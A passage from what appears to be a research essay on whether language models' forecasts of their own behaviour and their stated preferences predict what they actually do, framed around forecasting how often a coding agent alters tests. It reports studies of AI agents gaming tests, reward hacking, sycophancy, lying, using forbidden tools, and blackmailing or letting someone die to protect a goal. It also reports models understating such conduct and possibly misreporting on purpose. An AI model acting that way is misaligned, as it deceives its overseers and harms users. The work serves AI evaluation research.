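Unlike a shopper who has answered a survey, a language model starts each new session with no memory of the last one, unless the agent keeps notes or memories, which the engineer has to clear. The engineer can therefore ask about intentions in one session and observe actions in a fresh one, as many times as necessary. The engineer can also copy a job halfway through, ask the copy what it will do next, discard the copy and let the original continue. The answer then reflects what the agent has found in the code, and the question never appears in the original session. Statements from the middle of a job need their own fitted line, because they draw on more information than statements made before it starts.

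## Whether a model's forecasts of itself carry information

Even with flawless paired data, the fitted mapping is useless unless the agent's answers vary with its actions. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 gave some reason to expect that they do. A larger study in 2026 checked whether the answers were about the model giving them and found very little information in them.

### The early evidence

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses. One question showed the model a list of animals and asked what the second character of its reply would be if someone told it to continue the list. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers found the correct answer by having the same model continue the list in a separate session. Each model trained on 30,000 examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on kinds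 of prompt that had not appeared in training rose from 33 to 49 percent.

The researchers then trained other models on the same examples to test whether they could predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself could. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 percent. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on another model's answers. Its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35 percent of the time and the old behaviour 22 percent, although the model had not been trained to forecast the new behaviour.

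Another result from Binder and colleagues is more relevant to a logit mapping. The training examples contained only the most likely response to each prompt, with no information about probabilities. Yet when they drew many forecasts and many responses, the two distributions were similar. On the animal lists, the average deviation between them fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 for Llama after training on its own behaviour. For GPT-4o trained to predict Llama, the deviation fell only to 21.3.

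In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way, but not to describe themselves, and then asked them for a description. The behaviours included preferring risky gambles to safe payments, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation so that the other person says a chosen word (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*). The models could often describe what they had learned. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives the example "The code I write is insecure".

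Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. Even with a very small change to the weights, the models described themselves correctly in every response about gambles, 85 percent of those about code, and 56 to 66 percent of those about the word game. Adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity had nearly the same effect. An engineer can learn from a fixed pattern which of two agents tends to write insecure code. It is much less clear whether the engineer could also learn on which jobs one agent will do so, and the slope of the mapping depends on differences between jobs.

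Binder and colleagues also found that their models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The researchers suggest that a model may answer by internally simulating the start of its response, which would work for one word but not for a review. Simulating a repair job with hundreds of steps would be much harder still. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

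Researchers disagree about whether any of this is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model in Binder's experiment has access to something an outsider lacks, but argue that running the ordinary computation for a prompt is different from monitoring it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar interpretation, that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

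The mapping can work without introspection. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a self-report as a success whenever it agrees with behaviour, whether it draws on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. By that standard Llama's 74.5 percent is a success, although GPT-4o did as well. But if the accuracy comes from general knowledge, the engineer might get the same or better information by asking about something other than the agent.

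### Nine tests of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar designed their 2026 study around that comparison. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and counted the two settings as separate models, for a total of 12. The nine behaviour tests came from public benchmarks. Each has between 7 and 33 situations in the final test set, and the score is the correlation between the forecast and the measured action rate across those situations.

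| Test | What the model might do | Forecast from a description | Forecast after seeing the exact items | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Treat applicants differently by age, sex or race | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Use a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Capability | Answer exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
| Sycophancy | Abandon a correct answer when the user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
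| Reward hacking | Pick an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| Airline rules | Make a booking change that the airline's policy forbids | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Airline transfers | Hand the customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Assert something it doesn't believe | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die to protect its goal | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |
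| Average | | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 prediction methods and recorded 13 expectations before scoring the test set. Nine held as written, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures weakened the case for self-knowledge. On the development data, which they had used to choose the settings, models had seemed to show some self-knowledge on PropensityBench and Capability, but this disappeared on the test set.

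Random error in the measured action rates limits how high these correlations can go. If two independent measurements of the same rates would correlate at 0.64, even a perfect forecaster would correlate with the measured rates at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They kept only combinations of model and test with ceilings above about 0.71. In these, forecasts made after seeing the exact items reached a median of 27 percent of the ceiling, so noise in the measurements does not explain the poor results.

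They also estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model. If *r* is the correlation between a model's action rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, for example, the share is 0.44. It was only about 0.04 for Capability, because largely the same subjects are hard for all models, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. A model could therefore do well on those two tests using only information about what is hard or tempting for models in general. On the airline rules the share was about 0.97, so there was a lot of model-specific information to forecast, yet the forecasts were close to useless. However, that test had only seven situations per model, and models may be unable to report some of this information.

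### Answers that fit other models just as well

To test whether a model's forecast is specific to that model, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same but asked how often "capable AI agents in general", rather than the model itself, would take the action. They also tried predicting a model's behaviour from what the other models had said about themselves.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
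|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model about itself, given its measured rates in other situations | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model about itself, given the exact items | +0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, given the exact items | +0.28 |
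| Other models about themselves, given the exact items, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

The model did no better in any of these comparisons by talking about itself. With the exact items, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance. The lead of the other models' answers is too large for that, but part of it probably comes from averaging many answers, which removes noise. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

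A more direct check is whether a model's forecasts reflect how it differs from other models. Suppose an agent alters tests more often than other agents when the deadline is short. If its forecasts reflected this, its forecast for itself on those jobs should be higher than its forecast for agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the difference between the two forecasts with the difference between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. The correlations for four versions of the questions were between −0.03 and +0.05.

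Larger models' forecasts were not clearly better. On the four tests where a comparison was possible, the correlation between forecasts from a description and behaviour was 0.02 higher for frontier models than for the smaller models. The plausible range for this difference, −0.12 to +0.17, is wide enough to include a modest improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer questions about themselves using a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. This fits both sets of results. A model could use such a theory to predict that a user's objection will often change its answer, but not to detect that it differs from other assistants.

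### Forecasts at the wrong level

Models also understated what they would do, and their forecasts from a description averaged 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The gap was 42 points on PropensityBench, 34 on MASK, 12 on the airline rules and 2 on reward hacking. Naming the model as the subject made the bias worse. Forecasts about "you" were 15 points lower than forecasts about AI agents in general on the six tests where a high rate means harm, but 7 points higher on Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model.

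The intercept can correct this kind of error. If an agent always states one fifth of the true odds, the intercept a is ln 5, or 1.61, and the slope is 1. The mapping then converts a stated 2 percent to 9 percent and a stated 10 percent to 36 percent. But an intercept fitted on reward hacking would correct almost none of the understatement on PropensityBench, so each kind of behaviour needs its own paired data. The generic question reduced the average bias from −19 to −7 points, but partly because it overstated reward hacking by 31 points. Its average absolute error was slightly larger than that of the question about "you" (27 points against 25).

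Andric's 2025 study of altruism in 24 models, *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, found a similar bias. Each model rated itself on 15 statements about altruism. It also faced 17 choices three times each, all between a selfish option and a generous one, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The self-ratings averaged 77.5 percent of the way up the scale, but the models chose the generous option 65.6 percent of the time. Eighteen models rated themselves more than 5 points above their behaviour, five were within 5 points, and one rated itself more than 5 points below. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself at 89 percent but choosing the generous option 56 percent of the time.

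The direction of the bias is more certain than its size. Andric converted self-ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 to percentages, but a rating of 5.65 is not a forecast that the model will be generous in 77.5 percent of choices. With 17 different scenarios per model, a gap of 5 percentage points for one model could easily be due to chance. The scenarios also asked what the model would advise a friend to do, while the scale asked about the model itself. A fitted line doesn't need the two scales to match, but it does need higher self-ratings to go with more generous behaviour, and on this the study is inconclusive. Across the 24 models, self-rating and behaviour correlated at 0.36, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.66. Even a clear correlation would only have shown that more altruistic models rate themselves higher, not that any one model can predict in which situations it will be generous.

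### Forecasts in no useful order

A fitted line can't help if the statements fail to rank situations by how likely the model is to act, because it keeps the situations in the order the statements give them. In an ordinary straight-line fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the actions to the spread of the statements. The logit mapping behaves much the same way. When the correlation is 0.04, the line is almost flat and every forecast is close to the base rate.

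Suppose the coding agent's action rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between jobs. Forecasting the base rate for every job would then typically be wrong by 6 points. A line fitted to self-forecasts that have correlation *r* with the action rates reduces this error to 6 × √(1 − r²). With r = 0.04, the typical error is still about 6 points. It falls to 5.8 with r = 0.24 and to 5.1 with r = 0.53. These correlations are averages that hide differences between models and tests, but they show how little a line fitted to typical self-forecasts could reduce the error.

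A line fitted to a small sample can predict worse than the base rate. With 23 situations and no true relation, chance alone will often produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The engineer would fit a slope to that chance correlation and then apply it to new jobs. Blandfort and Pawar saw something similar when they learned the direction of each model's answers from part of their data, which on average made the predictions worse. The main exception was sycophancy, where some models consistently rated themselves as firm on the subjects where they gave way. Learning the direction in that case raised the correlation from +0.23 to +0.35 for comparisons between pairs of exact items.

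If the answers never vary, the data contain no information about the slope at all. Suppose the coding agent says "0 percent" about four jobs and then alters the test in 0, 2, 6 and 16 of 100 runs. The base rate is 6 percent. The engineer reads "0 percent" as a quarter of a percent, which has a logit of −5.99. The best fit only requires that a + b × (−5.99) equal the logit of 6 percent, −2.75, and infinitely many lines do this:

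| Slope b | Intercept a | Forecast after "0 percent" | Forecast after "5 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −5.75 | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| 0 | −2.75 | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 6 percent | 23 percent |
| 1 | 3.24 | 6 percent | 57 percent |

All four lines fit the data equally well. Whenever the agent says "0 percent", they all predict 6 percent, both for the job where it never altered the test and for the job where it did so 16 times. If the agent says "5 percent", the engineer cannot tell from the data whether to expect 1 percent or 57 percent. Software may drop the statement from the model or report a slope of zero. Either result comes from a setting in the software and can hide the problem.

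On PropensityBench, flat denials gave forecasts of 0 percent, while the measured rate averaged about 42 percent. A fitted intercept would raise every one of these forecasts to about 42 percent. This would bring the average forecast much closer to the measured rate, but all of the improvement would come from the measured runs.

A few nonzero answers among many zeros can also be misleading. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, a question phrased in slang got a nonzero answer for only one of 23 PropensityBench situations. The answers had a correlation of +0.37 with behaviour, entirely because of that one answer.

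### Adding other predictors

If the statement alone is too weak, the engineer can put other information beside it. Other models' behaviour was the best predictor in the study, and it enters the mapping as a second term:

logit(p) = a + b × logit(s) + c × logit(m)

where *m* is the average action rate of other models in the same situation. The coefficient *b* now measures only what the statement adds to *m*. Blandfort and Pawar measured this contribution as a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between forecast and behaviour after removing what other models' behaviour already explains. It was +0.04 for forecasts from a description, with a range that includes zero, and +0.12 for forecasts made after seeing the exact items, with a range from +0.05 to +0.20.

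The gain from the model's forecasts, a partial correlation of +0.12, is real but small. Other models' behaviour, at +0.53, explains about 28 percent of the variation between situations, and the forecasts add about one percentage point. Most of the gain came from DiscrimEval and sycophancy. It may not be self-knowledge, since the forecasts can reflect something about an item that the other models' average doesn't capture. The source wouldn't matter to the engineer, who might not be able to use the information anyway. On the development data, a weighted combination of the model's forecasts and other models' behaviour reached +0.56, less than the +0.61 from other models' behaviour alone.

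Getting *m* for a new job, however, requires running other models on it, which may take as much compute as running the agent itself. Using *m* makes sense when those runs already exist. For example, a company replacing its coding agent may have records of how the old one handled hundreds of jobs, and could use them to forecast the new one's behaviour. But on the airline rules, other models' behaviour correlated at −0.09 with the model's own, so such records could be useless.

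An easier option is to ask the model about AI agents in general instead of itself. On PropensityBench, answers to this kind of question did vary between situations. They correlated with behaviour at +0.26 when the model saw only a description and at +0.43 when it saw the exact items. The engineer can ask in how many of 100 runs a capable coding agent would alter this test, and fit the line to the answer. The line would have the same form, but its input would be a prediction about agents in general rather than a stated intention.

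### Training a model to forecast itself

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing itself accurately, so special training might help. Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's experiment with four newer models and got the same result. With this training, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting features of its next response rose from 46 to 74 percent. But its forecasts of how often it would act in a described situation hardly improved; their average correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19. On PropensityBench, it still answered 0 percent to every question.

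They also trained models directly on action rates. Using yes-or-no questions about the model's attitudes and behaviour, they taught each model to forecast how often it would say yes to a group of similar questions. They then tested whether the models could forecast how much more often they affirm a behaviour when "yes" is the affirmative answer than when "no" is. The correlation between Llama's forecasts and the actual difference rose from +0.46 to +0.93 on categories of question left out of the training.

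The training also changed the models' behaviour. Llama's differences moved by 27 percentage points on average, against 5 for Gemma 4 31B. A model trained on its own record may therefore describe how it behaved before the training. Its behaviour can also become more typical of models in general, which makes it easier for anyone to predict. On DiscrimEval, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but other models' behaviour also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12. With that second increase subtracted, all four models still gained something on DiscrimEval, but there was no consistent gain on the other tests.

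Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation for why the two kinds of training don't help each other. When a model reads a prompt, the computation that produces its next word contains information about that word, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. No single computation contains information about how often the model acts across many situations. Training can make the model memorise a rate for a group of similar questions, but that rate doesn't help it predict the rates for other groups. They have not tested this explanation inside a model.

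An engineer could train a copy of the agent to forecast the original, which would leave the original's behaviour unchanged and its paired data valid. Nobody appears to have tried this for an agent's action rates. Binder's results suggest that a copy might learn faster than a different model, at least for short responses. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* also reports that training improves self-reports, for instance about whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. However, its tests of transfer between models suggest that the models got better at predicting behaviour without gaining special access to its causes. If so, a different model might forecast the agent just as well.

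### The case for asking anyway

A defender of the method can blame poor forecasts on the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, in separate sessions, questions matched to a specific task predicted honesty (+0.53) but not sycophancy. But when Blandfort and Pawar added a full account of how they measured each behaviour, the forecasts got slightly worse. For reward hacking, the account made clear that the action was to choose a wrong answer for points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast dropped from 75 percent to zero. This is a problem for the principle of compatibility, because the question that matches the action most exactly may also be the one most likely to produce a denial.

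An engineer who needs to forecast only one agent has an advantage over a researcher, who wants a question that works for every model. The engineer could search for wording that works on that agent, provided that the final test uses new jobs. On PropensityBench, a question in slang, with a clause saying that models do this all the time, got Llama 4 Maverick to give varied answers, which correlated with its behaviour at +0.47 in repeated batches. The same question failed with the other models that Blandfort and Pawar tried. Each model would need its own line in any case. In Kocielnik's honesty task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated attitudes correlated with its behaviour at −0.73 even with the questions still in view, while the average over all models was +0.67.

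Evidence is mixed on whether narrower and less embarrassing behaviours are also easier to forecast. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked models how wordy they are, which there is little reason to hide. Their answers correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly individual models agreed with statements about four traits with how they acted in scenarios based on those statements. For some models, the relation was negative. Binder's successes came from responses so short that, as the researchers point out, one could simply run the model instead of asking it for a forecast.

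A model's explanations of its answers may contain more information than its forecasts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used these explanations to help a second model predict the first model's behavior. In every model family tested, a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other families. The models were explaining answers they had already given, so the result does not show that a model can forecast an action from a description alone. It does suggest that it is useful to record what an agent says about its past actions as well as what it says it will do.

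The study by Blandfort and Pawar has limits. In three of the nine tests, the situations differ only in the academic subject of the questions, and there is no obvious reason why a model should be able to predict that it gives way more easily on law than on chemistry. An engineer's jobs may differ in more obvious ways, such as whether there is a deadline. In the tests with agents, the models saw only the start of a task, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to predict. Some frontier models misbehaved so rarely that there was nothing to rank, and the study could not establish whether they had recognised that they were being tested. It used only brief reasoning, and it could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

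None of these limits is a reason to expect informative answers. On agentic misalignment, the correlation was only +0.19 even though the situations differed in the agent's goal and in the threat to it. But an engineer can test the coding agent's answers without extra runs, because the runs used to fit the line can also test it. The engineer asks the agent about the same jobs twice, once about itself and once about coding agents in general, and fits a line to each set of answers. If the line based on the agent's answers about itself beats neither the base rate nor the other line on jobs left out of the fit, there is no reason to keep asking the agent about itself.

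## Stated preferences as the predictor

A model that forecasts its own actions poorly may still act on its preferences. Blandfort and Pawar's tests give some reason to hope so, because comparisons predicted behaviour better than questions about rates did. However, a preference contains less information about the situation than an intention does.

### From pairwise choices to a scale

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences by showing it two options at a time and asking which it prefers. The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a score θ for each option. Elo ratings can express the same scores on a scale where a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

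When the options are two actions in the same job, the difference between their scores is the log-odds of preferring one to the other, and it can replace logit(s) in the mapping. If *p* is the probability that the model acts on option *i* and not option *j*, then

logit(p) = a + b × (θ_i − θ_j)

Suppose that in one job the coding agent prefers an altered test to an honest report of failure in 5 of 100 comparisons, a difference of −2.94. With a = −1 and b = 0.5, the forecast probability that it alters the test is 8 percent. In another job, where it prefers the altered test in 20 of 100 comparisons, the forecast is 16 percent. The engineer has to ask the agent about each job separately, because one general preference would give every job the same forecast.

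*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences form a consistent order, a single score describes each option, only differences between scores matter, and comparisons are independent. Real choices often violate these assumptions. *Social Priors* (2026), which measures models' preferences among tasks, gives its scores a meaningful zero by letting the models opt out and fixing that option's score at zero.

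The logit form is exact when a model makes a choice in a single token. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the model's internal scores for the answers "A" and "B" act as utilities, and that temperature sets the amount of noise. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which turns an 80 percent preference into 94 percent, so the engineer has to measure every preference at the same temperature. They also found that twelve models ranked investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences varied. Reordering the options, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The mapping uses strength as well as order, so this instability adds noise to its input.

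Some studies use a Thurstonian model instead of a logistic one, treating each option's utility as a draw from a normal distribution. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) fits a Thurstonian model to 10,296 pairs of scenarios. The Thurstonian curve is close to the logistic one, so the choice between them matters much less than whether the scores predict anything.

### Donations, refusals and work

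The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the most direct check. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients. The models went through all 2,556 pairs five times, choosing the recipient with the more positive impact on the world. When the models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings correlated at .91 to .92. The researchers then observed the models' behaviour in separate queries.

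| Behaviour | Rank correlation with preference, by model |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | .94 to .98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | .80 to .91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice, more often for less-preferred entities | .57 to .83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly when the prize goes to the entity | .64, .55, .15, −.10 and −.24 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because the two prompts were similar. One asked which entity has the most positive impact, and the other asked which one a lottery winner should donate to. Both described the matter as subjective and asked for a name. If a model recommends donating to whichever entity it thinks has the most positive impact, the correlation will be close to 1 and will mainly show that the model's opinion is stable.

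The refusals are better evidence, because the preference question doesn't mention refusing. Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts each request took to get a usable answer. The correlations of .57 to .83 are for totals over all the comparisons that involved an entity. For single requests, however, a regression on the scores of both entities explained only 5 to 31 percent of the variation in the number of attempts. A general preference predicts a total much better than it predicts a single act, as is also true of attitudes to religion and religious acts.

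In the reading test, a user promised to donate a $1,000 prize to a named entity if the model answered a true-or-false question correctly. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred. A third tended to be less accurate for preferred entities, but the difference was significant only on a second, smaller set of questions. The other two showed no clear relation. For the model with the rank correlation of .64 between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most-preferred, a change of 0.06 in log-odds. A rank correlation can be high even when the fitted line is almost flat, and a forecaster who ignored this model's preferences would predict its accuracy almost as well.

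Three of the models sometimes refused the reading questions. One refused more often for entities it stated a weaker preference for (a correlation of .69), another for entities it stated a stronger preference for (−.54), and the third showed no significant relation. A line fitted to either of the first two models would therefore give forecasts in the wrong order for the other.

To test longer work, the researchers gave the models tools and set them 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges. They promised a donation to one of each model's five most-preferred or five least-preferred entities. They found no effect of preference on success, but acknowledge that the test could have missed a small one. With 2,650 runs of the research tasks per model and a success rate near one half, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while the effect on reading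 was less than 1 point.

### Preferences as incentives

If models try no harder for causes they prefer, it may be because they can't do any better on the task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore first found tasks on which effort makes a difference. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the experiment, telling models to give their absolute best did not improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Models may therefore already do their best on benchmarks like those that Slama and colleagues used, in which case preferences could have little effect on their scores.

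Zhou and Ackerman measured seven models' preferences about political policies and about saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted preference scores predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fit. Each model then entered imaginary writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman compared texts written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with texts written for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the pairs without seeing the outcomes.

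| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text | Clear effects among 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less-preferred | 51.2 percent | 0 |
| Instruction to try hard against none | 76.8 percent | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 percent | 10 |

The range for the first figure was 48.7 to 53.6 percent, so any average effect was small. Larger gaps in preference did not help, nor did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays. The models did register the outcomes, since they wrote worse texts when the prize would fund something plainly harmful, and those texts won 40.5 percent of the time against texts with no stated outcome. This makes it less likely that they ignored the preferred outcomes because they treated the competition as fake.

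The seven models excluded the latest frontier models because of cost, and language models judged the quality. A more important limit for a forecaster is that the experiment measured effort, and an agent that tries no harder to save pandas could still act on a preference between two ways of finishing a job. The blog post's figures also show one hint of an effect at the largest gaps in preference, where models seemed to write worse for policies they strongly disliked.

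### Preferences inferred from decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from medical decisions by GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Given a patient's details, the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate query it stated the probability *p* of the illness. The researchers then looked for the costs of a missed illness (c_FN), a false alarm (c_FP) and a deferral that best explained the decisions. In their model,

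log-odds of diagnosing the illness over ruling it out = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP

If the penalty is 6 for a missed illness and 2 for a false alarm, the model diagnoses the illness rather than ruling it out 60 percent of the time when it believes the probability of illness is 0.3, and 23 percent of the time when it believes the probability is 0.1. Its decision changes with its belief even though its preferences stay the same.

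A single stated preference can give different forecasts for different jobs, provided that the agent's confidence varies sensibly and the agent acts on it. Suppose the coding agent assigns a penalty of 4 to altering a test and 3 to a failed repair, and believes that an honest repair will succeed with probability *q*. The log-odds of altering the test are then (1 − *q*) × 3 − 4. The forecast is 2 percent for a job where *q* is 0.9 and 13 percent for one where *q* is 0.3. Nobody appears to have tested this approach for an agent's misbehaviour.

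Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state the costs, either for the task in general or for a particular patient. They then checked how often the model's decision was the best one under each set of costs.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24 percent | 28 percent | 82 percent |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58 percent | 58 percent | 75 percent |
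| Llama 4 Scout | 55 percent | 60 percent | 61 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 percent | 32 percent | 73 percent |

The fitted costs have an unfair advantage because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, so the rule "always defer" would match those decisions just as well. The comparison shows that the uncorrected stated costs describe the decisions poorly, but not whether a fitted correction could make them useful.

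A better test of the fitted costs is whether they predict what happens when the prompt changes. The improvement predicted from the fitted costs correlated with the actual improvement at .56 when the researchers told the models which costs to use, but at −.26 when they gave the models the true probability of illness. Seeing a probability had changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their beliefs, and made them less willing to defer. So even preferences inferred from decisions may change with the prompt.

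### Preferences in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) puts stated and observed preferences on the same scale. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 answered 15 sets of questions adapted from behavioural economics, most of them about dividing money or giving some up for the environment. The researchers inferred how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They used those weights to predict choices in three games with a scripted partner.

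In one game, each player receives ten tokens and decides how many to contribute. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. Ignoring the environment, a player who values both payoffs equally should contribute everything, and a selfish player should contribute nothing. All three models' answers to the questions implied about equal weight on the two payoffs, but in the games their weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

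In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted from its answers. Errors in predicting the partner's payoff and the environment varied more between models and games. Abels and colleagues made these predictions only for the final round, when there is no future to plan for, so poor planning can't explain the errors.

An intercept might correct an error this consistent, but we can't tell whether there is also a useful slope from three models with nearly the same stated weights. The results were more encouraging when the researchers gave the models personas, such as one that cares only about its own earnings. The answers and the game choices both moved broadly as instructed, and for Gemma and Qwen, the personas that looked more altruistic in the answers also tended to be more altruistic in the games. But the models had the same persona instruction when answering and when playing,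 so this mostly shows that they follow instructions. Preferences inferred from one game generally matched those inferred from another better than the answers did, especially on the weights for money and the environment.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

A model's choice in a hypothetical scenario is still a stated preference. *Alignment Revisited* compared the general principles models stated with their choices in concrete scenarios, and found that the two differed by an average of 36 to 37 percentage points for two of the models it tested. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that both sets of answers are about imaginary situations. In their own experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose.

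The models preferred the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Other things being equal, that feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, so the models would choose a question without it about 86 percent of the time. Several models also strongly favoured either the first or the second task presented, so Wang and colleagues estimated that bias separately and removed it from the scores.

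In their design, the model names its choice on the first line and then starts work. This makes the choice real, but there is no separate statement to test against it. The experiment shows which tasks models pick but gives little evidence of how well they then do them. For some professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens to save money, which the models didn't know in advance.

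*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for each task in one session and, in another, choose between two tasks and carry out their choice. In every model, tasks with higher ratings were more likely to be chosen. This is the closest published work to the proposed mapping, with a motivation rating as the input. The effect may be modest. When models made the same choice twice, the chosen task's rating was 12 points higher on average, and the smallest coefficient was just above 0.016. If this coefficient is the change in log-odds per point, a 12-point lead raises the chance of choosing a task from 50 to about 55 percent in the weakest case.

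In a reply to a comment on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one of the researchers suggests that a model's rating of how much it would like to do a task may be a prediction of how well it would perform. This would not matter to an engineer as long as the ratings still predicted the model's choices.

### Resemblance or length

These results suggest that a model's statements predict actions that resemble statements, such as giving advice, better than they predict its behavior on long tasks. The donation advice results fit this pattern best, and the null results for agentic tasks and writing also fit. The motivation study fits if the action is choosing a task, since naming a task is much like rating it.

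Other results count against the idea that length is what matters. Preferences hardly affected the true-or-false answers in the reading test, which were one word long. The models' stated costs described their diagnoses poorly, even though a diagnosis is a single choice. Predictions of the contribution in the last round of a game, a number from 0 to 10, were wrong for all three models. Slama and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of preference differed between reading questions and agentic tasks. They found no significant difference, but the test was too weak to rule one out.

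In the successful cases, the model answers nearly the same question when it acts as when it states its preference. "Which is best?" is close to "Which should I donate to?", but it has little to do with whether a passage supports an answer. This is the principle of compatibility again, and it explains the failures on short tasks as well as long ones. It doesn't explain why refusals of requests for donation advice followed preferences in all five models, since refusing only slightly resembles answering the preference question. The studies also differ in their models, measures and kind of preference, so comparing them can't separate the effect of resemblance from that of length.

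An engineer could separate them with the coding agent. For each of a set of repair jobs, the engineer would measure how strongly the agent prefers an honest report of failure to an altered test, and then observe three actions in new sessions:

1. The agent advises a colleague whether to alter the test in that job.
2. The agent sees the job after an honest repair has failed, and only has to submit either the altered test or the report.
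3. The agent does the whole job from the start.

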